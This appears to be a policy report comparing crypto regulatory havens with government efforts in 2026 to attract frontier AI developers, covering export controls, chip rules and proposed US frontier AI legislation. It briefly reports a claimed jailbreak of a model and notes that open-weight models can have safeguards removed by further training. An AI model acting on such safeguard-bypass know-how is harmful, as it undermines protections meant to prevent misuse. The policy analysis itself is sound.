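The Binance case showed exchanges that a licence from a small country would not protect them if they also served Americans illegally. It may also have made supervised havens more attractive, because a firm already under American monitors had less to lose by letting another regulator examine its business. Binance completed Dubai's licensing process five months after its guilty plea, but it had begun that process in 2022, so the case can explain only part of why it got the licence.

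MiCA's effect on each haven depended on whether it was in the EU. Malta could now issue licences that let firms serve the whole EU, a market of about 450 million people, and its regulator's speed became its main advantage. The Bahamas and Dubai could still license firms to serve customers elsewhere, but an exchange that wanted European customers now needed a second company in the EU, with its own licence. If ESMA takes over supervision of the most significant exchanges, Malta could keep their offices and some of the jobs, but firms would have less reason to choose it for a quick decision.

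The US reversal removed one of the main reasons for leaving the country, the fear of an SEC lawsuit. This should hurt havens that depend on American founders, but there is little sign of it in Dubai, where the number of licensed firms was still rising in late 2026. Some of those firms may have applied long before US policy changed, and most of them probably came from countries other than the United States.

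The failure of the CLARITY Act may also have helped the havens. American firms can now operate in the US with less fear of prosecution, but they cannot be sure this will last. Keeping a licensed company in Dubai or the Bahamas is a fairly cheap precaution for a large exchange, especially if it already has foreign customers to serve from there.

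## Governments seek to attract frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that it might leave the EU, which was then drafting a law on AI, but it stayed. Because OpenAI is American, leaving would have meant withdrawing its products from European customers, not moving its headquarters. In 2026 OpenAI and its rivals still counted on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*.

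OpenAI could not have escaped the EU's rules by moving its legal home, as a crypto exchange could. It would have had to give up its customers there, so its threat to leave would have been expensive to carry out.

### OpenAI asks Britain for a lighter copyright rule

Two years later, OpenAI warned the UK that its copyright law would affect where AI companies grew. Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, much of it copyrighted. From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government consulted on four options for training on copyrighted work: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow it broadly, or allow it unless the owner opts out. The government favoured the opt-out, while OpenAI wanted training to be broadly allowed.

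OpenAI argued in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that investment would flow to countries whose rules encouraged AI development, and that skilled people would gather wherever companies trained their models. It expected an opt-out for rights holders to drive AI researchers out of the UK. OpenAI had chosen the UK for its first foreign office in 2023, and said such a change would make it difficult to expand its research there.

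OpenAI also said American copyright law had made it possible to invest in Stargate, its $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure in the United States. This claim is hard to test, since an American company has many other reasons to build at home. OpenAI had only a small research and engineering staff in the UK, so it was threatening to grow more slowly there rather than leave.

Still, this was jurisdiction shopping similar to what Malta had seen with crypto companies. In *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), OpenAI reminded the government that other countries were competing for the same investment and talent. The company wanted both legal certainty and a lighter rule. It accepted some conditions, such as using only lawfully obtained copies and taking reasonable steps to stop models from producing infringing material. The UK government (2026) reviewed the four options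 again, along with alternatives, in a report required by an act of parliament.

### London and the UK government approach Anthropic

The offers of 2026 arose from a dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using Claude on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

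Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within days. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* describes the letter as an invitation to move, but the passages it quotes are more modest. Khan praised the company's "steadfastness" and said London could provide a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". He asked to meet Amodei to discuss which AI safeguards were needed and how Anthropic could expand in the city. He also mentioned his commitment to train Londoners in AI skills.

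Khan offered no money, tax relief or change in the law, and as mayor of London he has little power over company tax or AI regulation. His letter was more a statement of political support than an offer with terms a company could accept or reject.

In April, UK officials were drafting proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and possibly pursue a dual listing, in which a company's shares trade on two countries' stock exchanges, according to The News International's *Britain woos Anthropic after US defence clash*. They planned to present the proposals to the company during an upcoming visit, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, supported the effort. A dual listing would have given London's stock market some of the business from a very large company without requiring Anthropic to leave the United States.

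Anthropic's shares began trading on the American exchange Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That account mentions no London listing, though the company could still add one.

It would also be hard to attribute any growth of Anthropic's London office to the British offers. Before the dispute became public, Fanny Potkin of Reuters reported that the company was hiring for more than 100 roles in Dublin, London and Zurich, so it may have already planned the jobs it added in London during 2026.

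### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put Anthropic's two newest models under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Mythos 5 had powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against their misuse. The controls gave foreign governments a much stronger reason to attract the company.

Anthropic now needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's non-American employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched off both models for all customers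 that night. Its older models stayed available.

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems against attack.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It believed the technique was narrow and would draw out similar abilities in models that rivals were selling freely, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

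Crypto firms had complained of similar uncertainty about the SEC. But many exchanges had wanted the SEC to leave them alone, while Anthropic was asking Congress for a law that could be used against it. Anthropic objected to how the government had made the decision.

Commentators disagreed about the government's motives. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its publicity. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected investors to wonder whether American AI companies were still safe investments. He also expected many Chinese-born researchers at American developers to return to China.

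The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In late June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he told the company in a letter that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any more (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). He publicly justified the change by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That standard is vaguer than fixing a jailbreak, and it would not help another developer predict whether its own model might be restricted.

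### Austria asks the EU to host Anthropic

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission while the order was still in force. He urged EU countries to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and proposed offering "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

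Pröll, worried about dependence on the United States, wrote that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the newest models overnight, and that a technology Europeans can use only with someone else's permission is "a dependency". The Decoder reports that Washington had also recently blocked or delayed foreign access to OpenAI's latest model, so the problem extended beyond one company's quarrel with the president.

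The Decoder took Pröll to mean that Anthropic should move its headquarters. His words could also describe a European subsidiary or an investment by European governments, and Anthropic was already hiring in Dublin, inside the EU. He asked the Commission only to look into the idea. The Decoder considered it unrealistic because, in its view, Anthropic was deeply patriotic and Trump was likely to retaliate. Two days after the letter became public, the Commerce Department lifted the restriction, which removed the immediate reason for a move.

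Europe would also have regulated Anthropic more strictly. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and request access to their most advanced models, though it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general AI models in July 2025, so it evidently found European rules tolerable. Pröll argued that Europe would free the company rather than constrain it, because Anthropic's approach to safety matched European values.

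### Offices in Seoul and Singapore

Anthropic was adding offices in Asia. Anthropic (2026) announced a Seoul office on 17 June, five days after the American order. It also signed a memorandum on AI safety with South Korea's science ministry. Potkin's earlier report shows that the company had planned the office before 2026 and expected to open it early that year. The dispute with Washington therefore can't explain the decision, even though the office opened during it.

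Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October. It was the company's fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). The company and the government also signed a memorandum of understanding, a document that usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties. They agreed to hold technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered to help with skills training and share data on how people use its models. Neither side announced a sum of money or a number of jobs.

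The first jobs that Anthropic advertised in Singapore suggest that the office was mainly for serving customers and running the business in the region. In early June it had four openings, in finance, product support and economic research, including one for an accountant to oversee the region's financial operations, according to Mothership's *Company behind AI tool Claude looks to establish operations in S'pore* (2026). None of the jobs involved training a frontier model. Anthropic's customers in Singapore included the government's technology agency, where more than 1,500 engineers used its coding tool, and DBS, a local bank that was introducing Claude.

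OpenAI made a larger commitment in May, when Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that the company would invest more than S$300 million (about $235 million) in the country. The plan centred on a laboratory for applied AI (the use of models in products and services), with roughly 200 jobs. OpenAI kept its headquarters in the United States.

By December 2026 no foreign government had persuaded Anthropic to move its headquarters. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* still described Anthropic and OpenAI as US-based after their announcements of 30 November. Anthropic had added offices abroad, but it would have needed staff near its foreign customers even without its quarrel with Trump, because nearly 80 percent of Claude's usage already came from outside the United States when Potkin reported on the expansion.

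This is almost the reverse of Binance's behaviour in Malta, since Anthropic did real business in Singapore without claiming to be a Singaporean company.

### What the governments were selling

Crypto hosts had offered various combinations of legal certainty, quick licensing, low tax and light supervision. The governments courting Anthropic offered mainly legal certainty. Pröll promised it explicitly, while Khan more loosely promised a "stable" environment. Neither the British proposals nor the Austrian letter, as reported, mentioned a tax break or exempted the company from safety rules.

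Governments could hardly have attracted AI developers with quick licensing. Malta and Dubai could attract crypto exchanges by promising faster licences because an exchange needed a licence to look respectable, or to open at all. In June 2026 the Trump administration had just published an executive order on testing advanced models before release, but compliance was voluntary and the order expressly avoided a licensing system. Until Lutnick's letter, Anthropic did not have to wait for a licence at home, so a foreign government could not offer it a faster one.

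Pröll also offered market access, but this was worth less than it sounded. Unlike a crypto firm without a MiCA licence, Anthropic already sold its models in Europe. An American order had cut off European customers, and Austria could not lift it. An office in Vienna would also have counted as foreign under that order, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the models there.

The capital on offer was also less valuable to Anthropic than it would have been to a young crypto company. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion when Austria approached it, and five months later the company raised tens of billions in New York. European governments might have helped, for example by funding data centres on their own territory, but Pröll gave no figure.

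Stability was therefore the strongest part of these offers. A government that had not called Anthropic a security risk or restricted its models without notice could plausibly promise more predictable treatment. But Khan and Starmer could not bind their successors, and a British or European government might also react abruptly if it came to see a model as dangerous.

The governments mostly promoted stability, capital and market access rather than light rules. But Khan also called London "proportionate and pro-innovation", and politicians often use such words when they mean fewer rules. If he and Amodei had gone on to negotiate details, the company might have asked for lighter treatment, as OpenAI had on copyright. The crypto hosts had generally passed laws or published rules before firms came, while the AI hosts were still writing letters, which took little effort and committed them to very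 little.

### Where the rules were already lighter

The offers to Anthropic are a poor sample of what other states might propose. The company was famous for refusing the Pentagon's terms and for emphasizing safety, so governments praised its values and offered to discuss safeguards. A state that wanted a developer with fewer scruples might make a different offer, perhaps in private. The offers to Anthropic can't show whether any government has done this.

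Some countries have lighter rules on particular issues. Since 2019, Japan has had a broad copyright exception that helps developers train models. Singapore's copyright law also allows data mining if the developer has lawful access to the material and uses the copies for nothing else. OpenAI pointed to both countries when it asked Britain for a similar rule. Neither law exempts a developer from testing a dangerous model, so the two countries are havens only in a narrow sense.

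Singapore also has the advantage of being outside the American restrictions on China. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Google had sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of three Chinese companies on a Pentagon list, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic refused to sell its frontier models to such subsidiaries. The sales come close to regulatory arbitrage, but it was the buyers who used Singapore registration, while the developers still trained their models under American rules.

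The most important jurisdiction with light rules was the United States, where the developers were already based. Trump argued that strict regulation would slow American progress and could let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He had also signed an order meant to curtail the states' AI laws, though many states continued to pass them. Unlike the crypto exchanges that had left hostile markets, an AI developer that wanted few statutory duties had little reason to leave the United States in 2026, if it could accept the risk of an order like Lutnick's.

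### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for American legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would be legally required to follow them, and the government could stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing it.

The table's descriptions of the proposals come from UA.News, InfoCom and Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026). The last column is a judgment of how strongly each proposal would tempt a developer to work elsewhere.

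| Proposed rule | What it would require | Reason to go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before a company trains or uses a frontier model internally, not only before a release | Weak: mostly extra work and disclosure |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Strong for a developer that expects to fail |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the company, with access like that of employees | Moderate: they would see trade secrets |
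| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Strong in a close race |
| Pacing | No training or use beyond set levels of capability unless safeguards keep up | Strongest: it could stop the main business |

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Suppose a company finishes a powerful new model on 1 January. Under a 90-day wait, it could not use the model to develop the next one until April, except for narrow purposes such as safety research. An equally capable rival in a country without the rule could start at once. The American agency could also extend the wait considerably, so the rival's advantage might grow.

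The power to block training matters for the same reason. Parekh thinks the second and fifth proposals together come close to a licence to train. This is harder to enforce against a firm abroad than a licence to sell, because the government can close its market to the firm's product but the public never sees the training. A developer might try to train a model abroad, use it only for its own research and sell nothing in the United States until much later.

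China's crypto bans of 2017 similarly pushed firms abroad. If Congress adopted Amodei's plan and no other government followed, countries that wanted AI developers could for the first time advertise binding rules much looser than those in the United States.

According to Parekh, Amodei intends his principles for American states and foreign governments too. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, so a developer could not escape them by moving from California to Texas. He also wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off China's remote access to data centres. If Congress did that, Chinese developers could not easily take advantage of a slower American industry, and an American developer would find it hard to train models in China.

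His plan could even make the United States more attractive to companies like his. It calls for a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions, which addresses Anthropic's complaint about the June order. A developer that wants predictability might prefer a demanding written law to light rules under which an order can arrive by letter on a Friday evening. But the plan's demands also give developers a new reason to leave. Whether that outweighs the added predictability will probably depend on whether a developer expects to pass the tests.

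Anthropic is unlikely to relocate to avoid the rules it has proposed. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators and announced a trial wait of 14 days after training a frontier model. It also postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next big model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller research continued. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. These steps were voluntary and milder than the law he proposed, but they still put a burden on the company.

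David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", shaping the law to protect itself from competitors. A less willing competitor might see the plan this way, which would give it another reason to look for a different regulator. But it would still need to explain why its model should be exempt from a test that Anthropic's had to pass.

OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They wanted common industry standards so that a careful company would not lose to a careless one. But they gave government no role and described no penalty, so a developer in another country could ignore such an agreement without relocating.

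They also proposed to measure a model's ability by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that developers calculate this measure differently, which makes comparison difficult. A lenient host could exploit that by accepting whichever calculation kept a model below the limit. Amodei's thresholds would have the same problem if each country's agency measured them differently.

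Other critics thought the plan was too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported it but doubted that risk reports and audits would have "teeth", since a determined company could game them. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would give companies determined to build such systems the strongest reason to seek a haven, because no amount of testing would make their work legal at home.

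None of this was law in early December 2026. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January, and Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Developers therefore had time to watch Congress, and foreign governments had time to decide whether to match American limits or offer an escape from them.

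## What a frontier AI developer could move, and who could stop it

A frontier AI developer trying to escape American limits would find it much harder to move than a crypto exchange would. FTX moved almost everything that mattered to it from Hong Kong to the Bahamas within a few months. A frontier developer has a legal seat, staff, data centres, stored models, testing arrangements and customers, often in different countries. A government that cannot stop one of these from leaving may still control another that the company needs.

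### What FTX had to move

When FTX confirmed its move from Hong Kong to the Bahamas on 24 September 2021 (CoinDesk, *FTX Moves Headquarters From Hong Kong to Bahamas*, 2021), its workforce was small enough to fit on one airliner, by either of two available counts. A guest on Acquired's podcast episode *FTX with Sam Bankman-Fried and Mario Gabriele*, recorded when the exchange was about two and a half years old, said it had 82 employees. *A tale of two crypto strategies* (Harty, 2022) suggests about 200, since investors who met Bankman-Fried in 2021 thought he needed 2,000 people instead. The two counts may cover different companies in the group.

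FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian company, had 83 employees by November 2022, according to the *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Joint Provisional Liquidators* (2023). Only 34 of them were local, and five worked in engineering and software development. Most of the expatriates left the country when the exchange collapsed.

FTX's main physical tie to the Bahamas was property. The liquidators found 52 properties that had cost about $255 million, more than twice what Reuters had counted, but most were homes and offices that the exchange could have run without. FTX's vehicles, furniture and equipment were worth about $3 million. The company never built the headquarters that the prime minister had expected to help create about 400 jobs, according to Fortune's *FTX broke ground on a $60M Bahamas headquarters in April* (2022).

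A frontier AI developer depends on specialised chips and electricity. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Each H100 can draw about 700 watts, so the chips alone needed around 11 megawatts, and developers have since built much larger clusters. Frontier developers also need far more capital than FTX did. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than 300 times what FTX spent on all its property in the Bahamas.

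Developers often rent data centres from cloud companies, so they could in principle let a contract lapse and rent elsewhere. But a small host state would have to find or build a large enough site, with enough power, before a developer could train its largest models there. The Bahamas took about two and a half years to write its crypto law, which required no such infrastructure.

### Six parts of a developer

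The table gives a rough judgment of how hard each part of an American developer would be to move.

| Part | What a move requires | Main obstacle | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A new parent company and shareholders' consent | Tax law and investment review at home | Moderate |
| Staff | Visas, and thousands of people willing to go | Rival employers at home | High |
| Training runs | Many thousands of connected chips and their power supply | Chip supply and export licences | High |
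| Stored weights | Copying a file | Export orders, fear of theft | Low |
| Testing | A small expert team with access to the model | Customer states that reject the results | Low |
| Service to customers | Servers with a good connection | Customer states that close their markets | Low, if customers' governments allow it |

Moving the legal seat is harder for an American company than it was for FTX, whose main company was Antiguan. US tax law generally treats a new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it, unless the group does substantial business in the new country. OpenAI also committed to stay in California when it restructured in October 2025, according to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Moving the seat alone would achieve little anyway, because the American government could still regulate the staff and data centres that stayed behind.

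Staff can refuse to move. A researcher who does not want to leave San Francisco can probably find a job with a competitor there, and a developer that moved to avoid safety tests might lose the employees who care most about safety. Some staff would move for enough money. But FTX needed to persuade only a few dozen people to live in Nassau, while a large AI developer would have to persuade thousands or split its research between countries.

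A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are much easier to move. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Running it still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did. Weights are therefore the part of the business most like a crypto exchange's software.

Testing could move almost as easily. A host state could open a testing agency with a few dozen experts and approve models faster than an American agency would, much as Malta approved exchanges quickly under the EU's crypto law. But no agreement like the EU's passport for crypto firms requires countries to recognize each other's tests of frontier models, so other countries might not accept a certificate based on lenient testing.

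### How the United States could hold on to a developer

The United States has the strongest hold on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put a rule into force on 19 November 2026. Its announcement, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from renting computing power in third countries to avoid limits on chip shipments.

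The rule also affects where an American developer could settle. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they are exempt, subject to reporting, if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, and the only exemption there is for transactions between preapproved entities (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The US government can therefore ration chips to both Singapore and Dubai, which competed for crypto firms.

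If an American developer with a data centre in Singapore moved its headquarters there, it would probably lose the exemption, and its suppliers would need an American licence for the next shipment of chips. If it kept its headquarters in San Francisco, the data centre could go on receiving chips without a licence. The rule thus gives developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States, but it lets them train models in Singapore.

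A developer that moved to London or Vienna would not face these licence requirements. The rule allows the Commerce Department to add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Adding an ally would be a hostile act, but an American government that had just lost one of its leading AI companies might consider it.

Controls on the models themselves are less settled. The Biden administration introduced a control on exporting the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but nobody enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. However, the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models showed that the government can restrict named models by letter. Such an order could arrive before a developer had copied its weights abroad, and employees who ignored it would risk prosecution.

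If an American frontier developer tried to leave by selling control to a foreign buyer, such as a state fund, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States would review the sale for risks to national security, and the president could block it. In March 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, from buying its American rival Qualcomm, even though Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States. Opening a laboratory abroad would not normally trigger the committee's review.

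Public contracts give the government less power. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, small sums compared with what these companies raise from investors. The government can do more damage by telling its contractors not to use a developer's products, as it did with Claude in March 2026. But Anthropic held its record share sale less than nine months later, so the dispute did not cut it off from private money.

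### Rules that follow the customer

Governments that host no frontier developer can still regulate what their residents use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as an answer to "regulatory flight", in which strict rules drive companies to places with looser ones. People are unlikely to move to another country to use a different model, and companies want to sell to them, so a rule on use still applies after a company moves.

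The paper describes a hoped-for "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because it is easier than making two versions of a product. But it lists regulatory flight among its open questions and presents rules on use as no more than a promising approach. Several contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which may have given them a good sense of what companies would accept to stay in a market.

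The European Commission has had strong powers of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission has someone to contact even if the company has no European office.

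The act also covers some AI systems whose providers never sell them in Europe. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), one of the act's recitals extends the law to companies in other countries if they intend a system's output for use in the EU, with the stated aim of preventing circumvention. The paper looks for ways around this. Suppose a recruitment firm outside the EU uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Paris, and an employee there approves the ranking before sending it on. The firm could argue that the French employer received a human decision. A court might reject the argument, but a regulator would first have to find out how much work the employee had done.

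### Regulate, evade, extend

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies must trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which national rules differ so much that companies can no longer sell one product everywhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the bargaining as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then adapt to the rules or evade them. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or extend its rules to conduct abroad that affects its citizens. A company that dislikes the result can still leave the market.

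Suppose, using invented figures, that the EU requires outside tests costing €400 million before a developer can sell a model. The developer has worldwide revenue of €40 billion and makes a profit of €4 billion a year in Europe. Instead of paying for the tests, it could spend €100 million on selling through a foreign intermediary and claim that the rules do not apply.

If the EU tolerates this, evasion saves the developer €300 million. If the EU extends its rules, the developer risks a fine of up to €1.2 billion, or 3 percent of its revenue. Evasion then pays only if the chance of the full fine is below 25 percent, because a quarter of €1.2 billion is €300 million. If the Commission also took the model off the market for a year, the developer would lose another €4 billion, and evasion would pay only if the chance of being caught were below about 6 percent.

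In this example, the threat of losing the market deters the developer much more than the fine does. It would leave Europe voluntarily only if compliance cost more than the €4 billion it earns there. But a small company that makes €1 million in Europe and would have to pay €2 million for tests will leave or evade the rules. If it has no assets in Europe, the Commission may never collect a fine.

Before closing the market, the Commission would have to consider the harm to European businesses that had built products on the model, and the risk that Washington would retaliate. The American order in June that cut off Anthropic's newest models hurt such businesses in the same way. A developer that knows this may expect the EU to tolerate a good deal, because the threat to remove a model becomes less believable as more Europeans depend on it.

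Companies can also withhold a product from a market without moving their headquarters. Lancieri and his co-authors note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This put pressure on European regulators and cost the companies only the sales they had postponed.

Lancieri and colleagues are less hopeful about a Brussels Effect than Anderljung and colleagues are. They expect countries to insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on others. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits this forecast fairly well. But their analysis mainly covers market access, and a developer must also decide where to train its models.

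### Training and internal use

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that later sells the model in Europe must document its training, so the Act indirectly regulates some of that training. If the developer keeps the model for itself, the Act gives the EU much less power over it.

Suppose a company trains a powerful model in a country without safety rules and uses it only to design medicines. It sells the medicines in Europe, where regulators check each drug for safety but have no reason to examine the model. If thieves copy the weights, or the model causes a serious accident inside the company, European law will have done little to prevent it.

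Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem. They noted that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers use models internally first and may use some only to create intellectual property that they sell in another form. They therefore suggested that governments might need to license development as well as release, at least for the most dangerous models. They compared this to American rules on experimental aircraft, which need special certification before anyone can test them, and on dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

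Licensing development would bring back the danger of regulatory flight, since a developer could avoid the licence by training elsewhere. Governments can reduce this danger by applying their rules to companies' work abroad. The United States could require any company with an American parent to meet US standards wherever it trains. Dubai similarly requires its licensed crypto firms to meet its standards when they work abroad.

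An American developer would then have to move both its headquarters and its training to escape, and could lose easy access to chips in countries such as Singapore. Export controls and a training licence would therefore work better together than separately. American inspectors would still need the host state's permission to enter a data centre there, and a state that had advertised itself as a haven might refuse.

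### Who would use a haven first

Smaller companies and people who misuse AI would find it easier to go offshore than frontier developers would. Nussbaum (2023) makes this argument in *Offshore* by comparing AI to offshore finance, in which a chain of companies in different countries hides who owns what. He imagines a firm that wants to use an unprotected model to produce election misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

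In Nussbaum's example, nobody moves a headquarters or builds anything. Each part of the arrangement may be legal where it takes place, and investigators would need help from five governments to piece the parts together. The November rule would hardly affect the arrangement. New shipments of advanced chips to Brazil now need a licence, but the Bermudian company would be renting machines that were already there. The new limits on remote access target companies from certain countries, and Bermuda is not one of them.

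In June 2023, when the most effective models were large and expensive and belonged to companies with a lot to lose, Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and spread to less constrained organisations. Open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to use, already make that spread easier. A small firm can download one, remove its safeguards with some further training and run it on rented chips, skipping the stage of development that is most expensive and hardest to move.

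He cites the shipping industry, where owners register large ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict rules, even though ships are easy to see and track. He argues that governments will find software even harder to constrain. But ships routinely move between countries, while a data centre stays in one place and needs a constant supply of power. The analogy therefore fits a company's legal seat or a copied model better than a large training run. Ports can also inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly, much as a country has power over a foreign AI service with customers there.

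Small firms may also have more to gain from evasion. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that conflicting national rules are hardest on companies that cannot afford the legal and technical staff to comply with them all, and that companies can use intermediaries to reach strict markets from permissive countries. However, laws written for frontier AI often exempt small developers, who then have no need to move to avoid them. But Nussbaum's propagandists would be avoiding rules on how people use AI, which usually apply to firms of any size.

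Nussbaum's scenario is hypothetical, but Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres concerned the US government enough that it wrote a rule about it. American law already restricted which chips these companies could buy, but they could rent the same chips abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia without moving its staff or legal seat.

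Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Meta used more than 20 times that number to train Llama 3.1, so the rule should cover a training run of that size. Smaller projects, such as adapting an open-weight model, could stay under the limit.

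A customer might try to stay below the limit by spreading its work over several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources or workloads. This makes it harder to split one large training run, because its chips have to exchange results constantly. A company with many separate small jobs could more easily split them between unconnected sites.

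BIS relies on private companies to enforce the rule. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Nussbaum had predicted that governments would enlist technology companies like this, as they enlisted banks against money laundering. He also warned that those efforts had not been overwhelmingly successful, since shell companies can hide a customer's owner from a bank and could hide one from a data centre too.

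The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. If a court decided that BIS had exceeded its powers, Chinese companies could again rent large amounts of computing power in third countries. The licence requirement for chips shipped to Singapore and the other named countries rests on more conventional export powers and might well survive.

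## Which haven failures and reputational costs would recur with AI

A host state could repeat many of the crypto havens' mistakes even if it attracted only a laboratory, data centre or regional office rather than a frontier developer's headquarters. The table lists six patterns from the crypto years, with a judgement on whether each would recur with AI.

| Pattern | What produced it in crypto | Does the condition hold for frontier AI? | Verdict |
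|---|---|---|---|
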